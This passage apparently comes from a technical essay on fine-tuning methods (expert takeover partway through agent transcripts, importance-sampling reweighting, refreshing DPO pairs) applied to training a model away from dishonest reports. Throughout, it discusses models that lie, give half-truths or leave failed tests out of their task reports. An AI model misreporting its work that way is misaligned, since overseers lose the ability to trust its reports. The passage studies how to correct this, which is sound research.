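The gains were modest, and the models lost most of the safety once they had trained on other data. The first row also suggests that age was not the main problem with the old pairs. An Alpaca-7B model had written them, so they were already close to the style of the Alpaca model being trained, yet new pairs still helped. Having 50 answers to choose from may have mattered more than their freshness. The method required half a million answers, with two scores for each.

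#### Letting a better model finish

Replacing only the last answer in a long transcript leaves the old model's earlier steps in place. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) addresses this problem for agents that fix software bugs.

Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that an agent trained only on an expert's complete records drifts further from them with every step, until it faces situations the expert never met. To address this, the model in training starts the task and a stronger model takes over partway and finishes it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the first model only on the stronger model's part.

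In tests on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, these mixed records worked better than the expert's complete records, and combining the two worked best. Training a model on records it had written entirely itself often made it worse, even though every record ended with a working fix. Some of these records contained bad habits, such as rereading files needlessly, and training reinforced the habits along with the fix. Computing the loss on the model's own part of the mixed records also hurt performance.

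For the developer, the new model would do the work and run the tests, and a more honest model or a person would write the report. This removes the situations the old model created as well as its words, and the loss mask keeps the new model from learning its own mistakes. The method requires a working environment for every task and an author who is reliably more honest than the new model, which a leading developer may not have. If the more honest author takes over only after the new model has lied, training can teach the new model to correct the lie but not to avoid telling it, and the confession experiments suggest that masking the lie can weaken even its learning to correct it.

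#### Reweighting by current probability

Importance sampling, described earlier, keeps the old replies but gives less weight to those that have become rarer. In the three-reply example, the lie fell from 60% to 2% and the half-truth from 35% to 8%, so their weights are 0.03 and 0.23. This weighting nearly removes the risk that comes from penalising replies the new model no longer gives.

This method needs no new replies or labels, but it does need the old model's probabilities. With long replies, most weights will be close to zero, so the developer may have little usable data. The method also does not correct a poor chosen reply. SFT on the half-truth would still push it up, though by 0.21 instead of 0.92. The tapered rule described earlier would not reduce that push at all, because it reweights only bad replies.

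#### Refreshing the data during training

The remaining option is to draw new pairs as the model changes. Tajwar and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model and applied DPO to the resulting pairs. In the two length tasks where good responses were rare, this worked better than DPO on fixed pairs and better than PPO. In the task where good responses were already common, all the methods did about equally well.

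Refreshing the data keeps it from growing stale during the run, and the old labels can still be used to train the reward model. But a reward model trained only on pairs that prefer half-truths to lies may give a high score to a new report that leaves out the failed tests. Refreshing would then reinforce the omission more efficiently than the old pairs could. StalePO's anchor answers need checking only once, before training begins.

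On-policy consistency training also takes more computation than SFT, because each step requires new responses from the student and a pass through the teacher for each one, while SFT can reuse stored answers. The developer can save some of this computation by using each sample for more than one update. In one of the length tasks, PPO learned about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, partly because it filters off-policy responses. A simpler method without that filter, which trained on the best of several responses, gained from a second update but did worse when it reused samples too often.
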